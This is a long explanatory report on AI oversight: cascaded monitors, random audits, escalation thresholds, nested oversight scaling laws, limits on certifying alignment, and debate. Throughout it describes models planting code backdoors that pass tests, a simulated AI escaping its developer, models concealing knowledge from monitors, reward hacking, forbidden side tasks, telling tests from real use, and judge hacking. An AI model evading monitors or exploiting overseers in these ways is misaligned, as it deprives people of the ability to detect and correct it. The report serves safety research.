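Mistakes at the first level can therefore do the most damage. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested a filter for malicious web traffic. One monitor caught 98% of a set of recent attacks when it read everything, but only 73% when a cheaper first level passed it a fifth of the traffic. A developer can reduce this loss by having the first level flag more, but the second level then has more to check.

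With two thresholds, as in Google DeepMind's filter, this means widening the band of scores that count as uncertain. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows how much this choice can affect the cost. If the dividing line is a score of 0.15, a band from 0.10 to 0.20 sends up only borderline cases, but a band from 0 to 0.30 sends up every case with a low score, which could be nearly all cases if most are harmless.

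### How random audits expose misses

People who read only flagged cases never see what the monitors missed. To estimate how much they missed, a company can have someone carefully read a random sample of unflagged cases. If 1% of a large sample is bad, then about 1% of all the unflagged cases probably are.

Auditing a sample of unflagged transcripts works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. But in the example, only one transcript in 1,000 was bad to begin with, so a monitor that caught nothing could have passed this audit.

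Auditing each level separately helps because mistakes can be much easier to find at one level than at another. In the example with two monitors, the first misses 50 bad transcripts among about 989,000 that it doesn't flag. A reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 to find one, which would take about 3,300 hours. The second monitor wrongly clears about 48 bad transcripts among only about 9,000 that it clears. A reviewer would find one for every 190 read, which would take about 32 hours, or roughly a hundredth of the time.

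A company could use its strongest model to audit the first level. At the ten cents per transcript assumed above, auditing 20,000 transcripts would cost $2,000. The audit would reveal faults that the cheap monitor misses and the strong model detects, but people would still have to check for faults that both miss.

Sumers and colleagues note that audits in which people read users' unflagged conversations may invade privacy and are impractical at the scale of modern AI services. A company auditing its own coding agents should have fewer privacy concerns.

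### Tiered Agentic Oversight

In a hospital, a nurse can refer a case to a physician, who can refer it to a specialist. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built an AI system with a similar structure to check medical cases for safety. One agent chooses which experts a case needs, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist, and another assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 has up to three agents, which screen the case quickly. Tier 2 has up to two, which review the case within their specialties, and tier 3 has one, which settles the hardest cases. All the agents are general-purpose language models with prompts that describe their roles.

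Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, explains its reasoning, and recommends whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or if the tier's discussion ends in favour of it, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or return it with feedback. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the escalations it received, and tier 3 accepted 70.1%. A final agent then reads all the opinions and gives a verdict. Letting a tier refuse cases saves work, but it also adds another point at which the system can miss a real problem.

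With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system matched the benchmark's answers on 62.0% of questions about medical triage (deciding whom to treat first), compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, 64.6% of its responses were appropriate, compared with 60.6% for a debate among several models. On two more benchmarks it gained about one percentage point, which is within the reported error. Results on a fifth benchmark are hard to interpret because the paper describes lower scores as safer but treats higher scores as better.

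In a comparison using Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system cost about six times as much as asking the model once and took an average of 19 seconds instead of about four.

Kim and colleagues found that removing the agents in tier 1 did the most harm. Using the strongest models in tier 1 and weaker ones in the higher tiers worked almost as well as using the strongest everywhere. A layered filter does the reverse and puts its cheapest monitor first. The importance of tier 1 makes sense because no other tier reviews a case that tier 1 fails to escalate. However, the removal experiment used the benchmark with the unclear scoring, so it is fairly weak evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, also reports that the lower tiers absorb up to 24% of individual agents' errors.

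The system could also ask for a human clinician. Its final agent was typically more confident in cases where it asked for help than in cases where it didn't. It had rated most of the cases where it asked as high or critical risk.

Six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios to test this part of the system. The system alone gave the benchmark's answer in eight scenarios, and the doctors' feedback raised that to twelve by correcting four answers without making any correct ones wrong. Four cases are too few to show much, and the doctors' own answers matched the benchmark only 51.8% of the time on average, which suggests that some of the benchmark's answers were debatable. The doctors agreed moderately well about when human oversight was necessary, but poorly about whether the system's recommendations were appropriate.

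### When should a weaker model escalate?

Asking for help while confident can be quite reasonable if a mistake would be very costly. Suppose a model has a probability r of being right, a wrong decision costs w, and a human check costs h. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − r) × w, so the model should escalate whenever this is more than h, which is when

r < 1 − h/w.

If a mistake is four times as bad as an extra check, the model should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.9%, so the model should escalate even when it is 95% likely to be right.

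This rule comes from *Act or Escalate?* by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), who tested whether language models behave similarly. They gave eight models decisions that depended on a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. The models then chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still escalated half the time at about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so replacing one model in a hierarchy with another could greatly change how many cases reach people.

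The rule assumes that whoever receives the case will get it right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a weaker model that hands work to a stronger but fallible one. If the stronger model is right with probability s, a handover costs e and a mistake costs w, the threshold becomes s − e/w. For example, if the stronger model is right 90% of the time and a handover costs 15% as much as a mistake, the weaker model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. The threshold is higher if the weaker model still has a lot of expensive work to do, since handing over would avoid that cost.

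Developers can also set the threshold for escalation by experiment. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a cheap commercial model that compares two answers and gives a probability for its verdict. They accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. This escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. On two harder sets of questions, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs, saving only a quarter of the fee. Li and colleagues recommend using about 100 labelled examples from the actual task to choose a cautious threshold. In their tests, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

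Another option is to choose in advance roughly what share of tasks to escalate. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) let a weak agent do computer tasks and transferred control to Claude Opus 5 when the weak agent's internal states resembled those from its past failures. They set the threshold for this transfer to match the chosen share. With one weak agent, the pair completed 73.7% of tasks and cost 19% less than Opus alone, which completed 72.9%. The weak agent kept watching after the handover and could make Opus reconsider a step. It did so in 31 tasks, of which 64.5% succeeded, compared with 48.4% of the same tasks without this check, though Wang and colleagues caution that they have not isolated the check's effect.

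### Confident mistakes

All these rules depend on a model's estimate of its own chance of being right, and such estimates are often poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition they tested. The models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but their implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. An overconfident model will act alone in cases where it needs help.

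Shaikh simulated what happens to a hierarchy when the weaker model's confidence becomes less reliable. At first, its confidence was a good guide to whether it would succeed. The two models together were right 95.2% of the time, and the weaker one escalated 47% of cases. Shaikh then made 30% of the weaker model's failures look like successes. Accuracy fell to 85.7%, and escalations fell to 37% of cases. Someone who saw only the number of escalations might have concluded the weaker model was improving.

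The simulation shows how the problem works, but not how common it is in real models. The experiments with real models found signs of it. JEV's confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style. The uncertainty score in *LEASH* was only moderately informative. Given one success and one failure, it ranked the failure as riskier 58% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure varied with the weak agent and with whether the score came from the start of a task or from a later step.

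Training can fix a model's rule for when to escalate more easily than its estimate of its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to write out the expected costs before choosing. When they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. Without being told, it made up accuracy figures and chose correctly about 84% of the time. In most real tasks, nobody can supply the correct accuracy figure for each case.

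A stricter threshold sends more of the doubtful cases for review, but it may never catch the mistakes a model makes with the most confidence. Random audits can catch them because they sample cases regardless of the model's confidence.

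## How likely is a chain of overseers to hold as the capability gap widens?

The hierarchies described so far mostly send difficult cases up to a stronger model, which is impossible when the system being overseen is already the strongest available. Nested oversight is one proposed solution. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the system people want to use.

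The chain holds only if every step succeeds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how likely that is. It models each step as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to evade its oversight, and measures how the overseer's chance of winning changes as either side becomes more capable. The results are discouraging for wide gaps, but the games are too simple for the exact percentages to be taken literally.

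### Separate ratings for overseeing and deceiving

The study measures skill with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If the overseer has a rating of O and the adversary a rating of A, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

Two sides with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer with a 200-point lead wins 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes Elo as a logarithmic version of a simpler scale, on which a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's strength by ten.

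Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for each game, one as an overseer and one as an adversary, since a model can be good at spotting faults without being good at hiding them. They had models play each other in both roles and chose the ratings that best fit the results. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

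The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat at first, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again as its general ability increased. A model too weak to play gains nothing from a small improvement, much as a toddler who can't make a legal chess move loses every game. Once a model can play, its skill rises with its general ability until it plays as well as the game allows. Two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would draw every time, so further intelligence wouldn't help either of them.

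One check used a counting game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token, then answering each of the opponent's moves with one that brings the two moves' total to five. The ratings showed both flat stretches and the rise between them. The strongest models also had higher ratings when they moved first, which makes sense if they had found the winning strategy.

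### Which side gains more from added capability

The slope of the rising stretch matters most for oversight. It is how many points of skill a model gains in a game for each extra point of general ability. Engels and colleagues compared the two sides' slopes in four games.

In Mafia, the overseer plays five villagers and the adversary plays a sixth character, the Mafia, who secretly eliminates a villager each night. Every day the players discuss who the Mafia might be and vote someone out. More capable models did better on both sides, but the extra capability helped the villagers more.

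In Debate, the overseer is the judge. Two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge must pick the correct one without seeing the text the question is about. More capable models were better judges, but they were no better at misleading a judge. This makes some sense because one debater always argues for the correct answer, so the judge is not obviously worse off if both become more persuasive.

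Backdoor Code is closest to the billing example. The adversary alters a working program so that it still passes the existing tests but fails on one input of the adversary's choosing. The overseer examines the code five times and decides by majority vote whether it contains a backdoor. Adversaries had lower ratings than overseers, but their ratings rose faster with capability, so a sufficiently capable model might be better at planting backdoors than at finding them. Most of that rise seems to come from better programming. Stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no more likely to escape notice than the working backdoors written by weaker models.

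In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from the company that built it while a monitor tries to contain it. Each side submits five actions for every simulated month. Gemini 2.0 Flash then narrates what happens and eventually picks the winner. Both sides improved with general ability, and the monitor improved faster. The researchers' summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that the monitors' results fit a straight line much more closely than the adversaries' did.

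### Why an extra step can help or hurt

If the steps are independent, the chance that a chain of n steps holds is the product of their separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The pass rates of layered filters multiply in the same way, so each extra filter loses some real cases. But in nested oversight, an extra step also makes all the others easier, because each overseer faces a model closer to its own capability.

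Suppose the first overseer has a general ability of 1,000 and a rating of 1,000 as an overseer. The target system has a general ability of 1,400, so the general gap is 400. Its rating as an adversary is 1,000, so the domain gap (the gap in skill at the game itself) is 0. Both slopes are 1, so a model with 200 more points of general ability is also rated 200 points higher in each role.

If the first overseer faces the target directly, it wins 50% of the time. The developer could instead add a model halfway between them, with a general ability of 1,200. As an adversary, this model is rated only 800, so the first overseer beats it 76% of the time. As an overseer, it is rated 1,200, so it also beats the target 76% of the time. The chain holds 57.7% of the time, which is better than the 50% for a single step.

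Now suppose the target has a rating of 1,400 as an adversary, which makes the domain gap 400. The model in the middle has a rating of 1,200 in both roles, so each overseer is 200 points weaker than its opponent and wins 24% of the time. The chain holds 5.8% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a single step.

| Steps | Domain gap 0: each step | Domain gap 0: whole chain | Domain gap 400: each step | Domain gap 400: whole chain |
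|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 30.6% | 44.3% | 0.03% |

For a general gap G, a domain gap D and slopes of 1, the formula behind the table is

P = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

The term D − G is the adversary's lead over an overseer of the same general ability, and G/n is the extra ability the overseer has to cope with at each step. When the domain gap is 0, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable adversary. Shorter steps bring each overseer closer to that advantage, so its chance of success approaches 91%. When the domain gap is 400, equally capable models are evenly matched, so shorter steps can raise each overseer's chance of success only towards 50%, which is not enough to make up for the larger number of steps.

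Adding a second step helps if each half succeeds more often than the square root of the original chance of success. If the original chance is 50%, each half must succeed more than 70.7% of the time, and 76% is enough. A 24% success rate for each half is too low when the original chance is 9.1%, because the square root is 30.2%.

Too many steps make the chain less likely to hold even when the overseer has the advantage, as the last row of the table shows. Engels and colleagues proved that when the advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general ability.

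Adding a step can help if overseers' skill rises faster with general ability than adversaries' skill does. Suppose an overseer and an equally capable adversary start evenly matched, but overseers gain two points of skill for each point of general ability while adversaries gain one. Over a general gap of 400, one step still succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps of 200, the first overseer wins 24% of the time, and the second wins 50% because its skill equals the target's. Both steps succeed 12% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the single step.

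### What happens as the gap widens

The study found that a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap stays fixed, which seems backwards. With a domain gap of 0, for example, the best chain holds about 88% of the time at a general gap of 800, compared with 57.7% at 400. This happens because a target with a larger general gap is much worse at the game than its general ability would suggest. The models between it and the first overseer are worse still, so they are easy to oversee.

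Developers can't expect this in practice, because a system that becomes more capable in general will usually become better at evading oversight too. It is more realistic to assume that overseers keep the same 400-point advantage over equally capable adversaries, so the domain gap grows along with the general gap. At a general gap of 800, the best chain has four steps and holds 33.3% of the time. At 1,200, it has six steps and holds 19.2% of the time. Each additional 400 points of general gap multiplies the chance that the best chain holds by about 0.58.

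A single step would do much worse, succeeding 9.1% of the time at a gap of 800 and 1% at 1,200. In this example, nested oversight slows the decline in success but doesn't stop it, and it needs more intermediate models as the gap grows.

### Estimates for the four games

Engels and colleagues applied the same method to the slopes and starting points they had measured, choosing the best number of steps for each game.

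| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the rates in the other games largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 100, it scores only 3.4. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other games, so 13.5% in Mafia is a real achievement. It is hard to see why random players would almost never win Backdoor Code, though, since the overseer there answers a yes-or-no question.

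In the three games where overseers gain more, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best elsewhere. Overseers are ahead at low levels of ability, which favours adding a step, but adversaries eventually overtake them. According to the researchers' summary, success falls close to zero at a gap of around 1,000. Debate is an exception because guessing keeps success near 50%.

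These rates are very far from what other industries require. According to the summary, US nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 Elo points for a single step of oversight to fail only once in 10,000 games.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The models in the study had Arena ratings between 1,103, for a small Llama model, and 1,377, for a version of GPT-4o. That range is 274 points, so a gap of 400 is wider than any the researchers observed. They got the estimates by extending the fitted lines, assuming that neither side's skill would level off. The estimates are too pessimistic if adversaries level off first and too optimistic if overseers do.

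The adversaries were also ordinary models instructed to deceive. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train the models to behave adversarially, but many were proprietary and could not be retrained. A model that had practised evading a particular overseer might do much better. The games are also short and have clear winners, whereas a code reviewer may never find out that a backdoor got through.

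Another large assumption is that the steps succeed or fail independently. As with layered filters, the result depends on how often failures coincide, so two steps that each succeed 76% of the time could both succeed anywhere from 52% to 76% of the time. Errors might also carry over from one step to the next. If an overseer misses a bad habit in the next model, the rest of the chain would depend on a model with that habit.

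Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability, because it records which answers people prefer, and they may prefer an answer for its style. Even a perfect measure of general ability would poorly predict how well a model oversees others if equally able models differed a lot in their skill at detecting deception.

A more basic problem is that winning a game by catching a backdoor does not make the model that wrote it trustworthy, yet nested oversight requires that model to become the next overseer. Developers would have to retrain the model, or test it over many games, before relying on it. Many games would help a weak overseer notice a persistently deceptive model. An overseer with an independent 10% chance of catching each backdoor would catch at least one of 20 about 88% of the time, but on average 18 of the 20 would get through.

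Repeated tests of oversight can also wear down a good record. Engels and colleagues consider a case where any failure leads to a permanent loss of control. If each test fails with probability p and the tests come τ apart, the chance of still having control after time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ).

If the chance of losing control is 10% each year, the chance of still being in control drops to half after about six and a half years. At 1% a year, it takes about 69 years.

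Engels and colleagues named the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, a co-author of the study, put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. That figure is close to the failure rates of 86% to 91% in three of the games at a gap of 400, but those rates depend on the chosen gap and on adversaries acting under instructions, so they do little to support a forecast about real systems.

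### Later evidence on wide gaps

No one seems to have published a rerun of the four games with newer models, even though the original experiments ended in April 2025. But several later studies test some of the same ideas.

Skill at Mafia does not seem to rise steadily with a model's general ability. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) scored models separately on deceiving, detecting deception and revealing information in a shortened version of the game, and found no uniform advantage for larger models. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best at detection and clearly beat Claude Opus 4.1. A developer choosing an overseer should therefore test candidates on the task itself.

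Models may also start out poor at detecting lies. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several studies of games like Mafia in which models lied convincingly but were poor at spotting lies. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026), a GPT-4 Turbo detector was worse at identifying the Mafia from transcripts of games between GPT-4o agents than from games between people. These findings are compatible with the steeper slope for villagers, since overseers can improve faster and still be bad at detecting lies.

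The evidence conflicts more directly on whether stronger models are subtler. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), monitors read the reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Larger monitors caught more of the cheating, but stronger models were harder to catch. The largest monitor, with 72 billion parameters, was not much better than one with 14 billion. *Seamless Deception* (2026) found that classifiers could often tell when a model with around 8 billion parameters was concealing knowledge, but failed completely on models above 70 billion that had been prompted to conceal it. The backdoor result may therefore be specific to code, or to the fairly weak models in that experiment.

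A weaker overseer can still be useful. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) tested monitors that questioned agents about their behaviour while the agents worked. Intensive questioning reduced how often agents completed a forbidden side task by 13.3 percentage points when the monitor was less capable than the agent, and by 27.2 points when it was more capable. Both reductions are relative to agents that were only led to expect oversight. Each figure pools only six pairings and the margins of error overlap, so the study does not establish that the capability gap caused the difference.

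*Trust Functions* (2026) built a chain of models, though for training instead of oversight. A model with 0.6 billion parameters labelled strategy-game examples to train a larger model, which labelled examples for the next, up to one with 14 billion parameters. The final model scored 39.1, only slightly more than the 38.1 it scored when trained directly on the smallest model's labels. Adding a learned filter at each step to choose which of the teacher's labels to trust raised the final score to 48.2. So a chain can build on its earlier steps if errors are filtered out along the way. But none of the models was trying to mislead the others, and deliberate errors would probably be harder to filter out.

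### Can any tower of supervisors be certified?

All these estimates include some chance of failure. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a chain of supervisors could never provide certainty.

The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to being safe on every input, since only some programs have that property. Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

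Suppose a supervisor checks a self-modifying AI, a second supervisor checks the first, and so on. To judge everything the AI might do, the first supervisor must be able to carry out any computation. If it also modifies itself, nobody can be certain in advance that it will keep supervising correctly. Every later supervisor has the same problem. If the chain is finite, nothing checks the last supervisor. Extending the chain forever doesn't help, because no algorithm can certify any supervisor in it.

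A weaker supervisor doesn't solve this, because it can inspect only part of the AI's behaviour, and some possible change to the AI would break the safety rule only in the part it does not inspect. This half of the argument applies to nested oversight, where each overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that scalable oversight has no safe middle ground between overseers too weak to detect a violation and overseers too strong to certify.

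That conclusion is broader than the theorem, because an algorithm that fails for some programs can still succeed for a particular one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, but point out that developers could build provably aligned systems from operations they have already proved to be aligned. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one fixed, finite system may be possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of computation. Such a check also doesn't establish what the system becomes when it changes itself.

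A developer can prevent many of those changes. A monitor with fixed weights does not rewrite itself, so the part of the argument about persistence doesn't apply to it. In Gumbau Mezquita's terminology, such a system would be narrow, even if it could do a very wide range of tasks. He also accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small set of permitted changes, though the limit makes the system somewhat less able to improve.

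Developers need to check an overseer again each time it rewrites itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about any system that changes how it improves. Earlier researchers studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it cannot fully simulate. Researchers don't yet know whether such guarantees can hold over a long series of updates to language models.

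### Assurance without certainty

A useful estimate of risk may be possible even though a perfect certificate of alignment isn't. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can formally certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs, but considers bounded or probabilistic assurance practical.

Gumbau Mezquita is more sceptical of statistical testing. He constructs a system that passes every test, however many are added, and fails on every other input. But this works because the system's behaviour depends on exactly which inputs the tests cover. If developers instead draw 1,000 tests at random from real use, a system that fails on 1% of inputs has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing them all.

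This defence works only if the system cannot tell tests from real use. That may not hold for current models, which often consider whether they are being evaluated. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular model can exploit the difference. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that no general theorem can settle whether a deployed system will fall into the gap he describes.

Probabilistic guarantees can also cover many steps. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers an agent that takes H steps. If a monitor misses at most a share δ/H of the violations at each step, the chance that the whole run becomes unsafe is at most δ. A miss rate of 0.01% per step, for example, keeps the risk over 100 steps to at most 1%. To set that rate, developers need examples that resemble the violations the monitor will have to catch, but a more capable agent may produce violations unlike those examples.

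*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested a guarantee of this general kind on an agent stronger than its overseers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed three fixes for each of 300 software problems. In half the cases it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability into the most thorough fix. Ten separate calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each proposal, and the system penalised fixes whose scores differed from those of a minimal fix that the researchers knew to be safe.

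The system adjusted the weight of this penalty after learning whether the fix it had chosen was harmful:

new weight = old weight + η × (harm − α),

where harm is 1 for a harmful fix and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm that the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one harmful fix raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so the rate of harm should settle at no more than about one in 20. Overman and Bayati, who designed the method, proved a limit on the average rate of harm after any number of decisions. The proof makes no assumption about how cases arise, so they can even be adversarial.

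Without oversight, 55% of the chosen fixes contained a vulnerability. With a target of 5%, 5.0% did, and with a target of 10%, 9.7% did. But at the 5% target, the system solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% if it always chose the minimal fix.

This is a counterexample to the idea that undecidability rules out probabilistic assurance, since the overseers never had to prove anything about Sonnet. But the method requires a safe action to fall back on and feedback afterwards on whether each choice caused harm. The researchers had this feedback because they had planted the vulnerabilities themselves. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee can tolerate some noise and delay in the feedback, but a developer whose reviewers never notice the payment fault would get no useful feedback.

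A low average rate of harm also does not protect against a single catastrophic action. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that when the range of possible tasks is large, limited samples systematically under-represent rare situations with severe losses. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the most safety-critical situations instead of spreading it evenly.

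## How does debate keep the judge's share of the work small?

Debate gives the overseer, or judge, the help of a second model as capable as the one being overseen, whereas in nested oversight each overseer faces a stronger model alone. The two models argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a small point, and the judge settles only that point. In the most favourable theoretical case, doubling the computation in dispute adds one bit to what the judge has to read. The debaters do the rest of the work, so the result depends on whether they can find each other's mistakes.

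### The debate game

In Irving and colleagues' debate protocol, two agents see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and the agents learn it by playing against copies of themselves.

Suppose one agent, the defender, says the billing change is safe. The other, the challenger, replies that two payments arriving together could overwrite each other. The defender points to a lock that lets through one payment at a time. The challenger answers that the lock works only within one server, and that the company runs three. The engineer can now count the servers in a configuration file without reading the other 12,000 lines.

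The full case for or against the change would be an enormous tree of claims, objections and replies. A debate follows one path through it. If both agents chose their best move at every step, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better from the final score of one game, without understanding the moves. An agent that drops its argument halfway and starts a new one loses, because switching concedes the first argument.

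Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, honesty is the best strategy, because a liar faces an equally capable opponent that is rewarded for exposing the lie. Making the liar commit to one answer also helps. In a small experiment, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer.

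### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, can describe what debate adds. In this description, a limited judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists call this limit polynomial time.

A judge working alone can answer only fairly easy questions. If an agent supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Adding an opponent lets the judge handle questions about which option is best. If the agent says Alaska is the best place for a holiday and somewhere better exists, the opponent can name it, and the judge has to compare only two places. Each further reply extends the range of questions the judge can handle.

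Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, a polynomial-time judge can decide every question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One example is counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. The defender states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the challenger says which. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After 100 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In all, the judge does about 100 additions and one primality test.

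The debaters, however, need to know how many primes there are in ranges far too large to count one by one. The proof assumes they have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, since they don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy is useful because it shows that a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn to do, provided the system is strong enough and training works.

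### Checking a single step

A debater can avoid being caught by using a vague term and choosing its meaning later. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes cross-examination, a remedy that came out of work at OpenAI in late 2019. A debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that has not seen the later argument. If the copy's answer conflicts with the opponent's current claim, the judge can see the inconsistency.

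Later theory uses a particularly simple form of cross-examination. The defender writes out every step of a computation, the challenger points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This works because if the inputs are correct but the answer is wrong, the computation must contain a first false value, and the step that produced it does not follow from the values before it.

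Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much the judge must read. They represent the computation as a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The number of bits the judge reads is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate the challenger chose, one gives the value the defender assigned to it, and two give its inputs. For a circuit of about a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits.

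If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't read much less than this. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places where the judge could ever look. The judge must therefore read at least log₂(n) bits for an input of n bits. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any question in PSPACE with an n-bit input, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log₂(n). They say around 20 bits are enough for a million-bit input, however hard the question is, but 20 is actually the minimum. If deciding who won the original debate takes a circuit of n² gates, their formula gives about 43 bits, which is still a tiny part of the record.

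The record itself stays the same size. For the million-gate circuit, the defender writes a million values, and the challenger may have to check them all to find the bad one. Doubling the computation doubles the work for both. Debate replaces human reading with computing power, which is usually a good exchange, but someone has to pay for that computing power in every debate.

Bits are also a poor measure of human time. Most of the 23 bits are just an address, and checking a gate takes no thought. In a debate about the billing change, though, one step might be a claim about how the payment provider handles repeated requests, which could take the engineer an hour to check.

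### Can the judge get the last step right?

The judge's verdict on one step decides the whole debate, so a mistake on that step makes the outcome wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that people might just stick to their existing beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate moved human judges towards the truth despite their prior beliefs, but they were still right only 57.6% of the time.

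Judges may not need to understand everything they check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, where the challenger says that a certain lemma contains the first mistake. The debate narrows to whether one statement follows from three others that both sides accept. A judge who has never heard of the objects in those statements might still see that the statement follows. The challenger cannot then object to the next line, because it has already committed to where the first mistake is.

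It is less clear that people can do this reliably. An argument can use a word in two senses, and a judge who doesn't know the word is unlikely to notice. Training rewards debaters for finding such weaknesses, so if judges consistently accept a certain kind of bad step, a debater can learn to end its arguments there. This is a form of judge hacking, which means winning approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right.

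### Does the question break into steps?

Debate also needs an argument whose steps people can check one at a time, and some of what a model knows may not come in that form. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. For example, an engineer who has seen similar code cause trouble may sense that a new piece of code will too. The engineer could be right without being able to give an argument, and so could an AI model trained on millions of programs.

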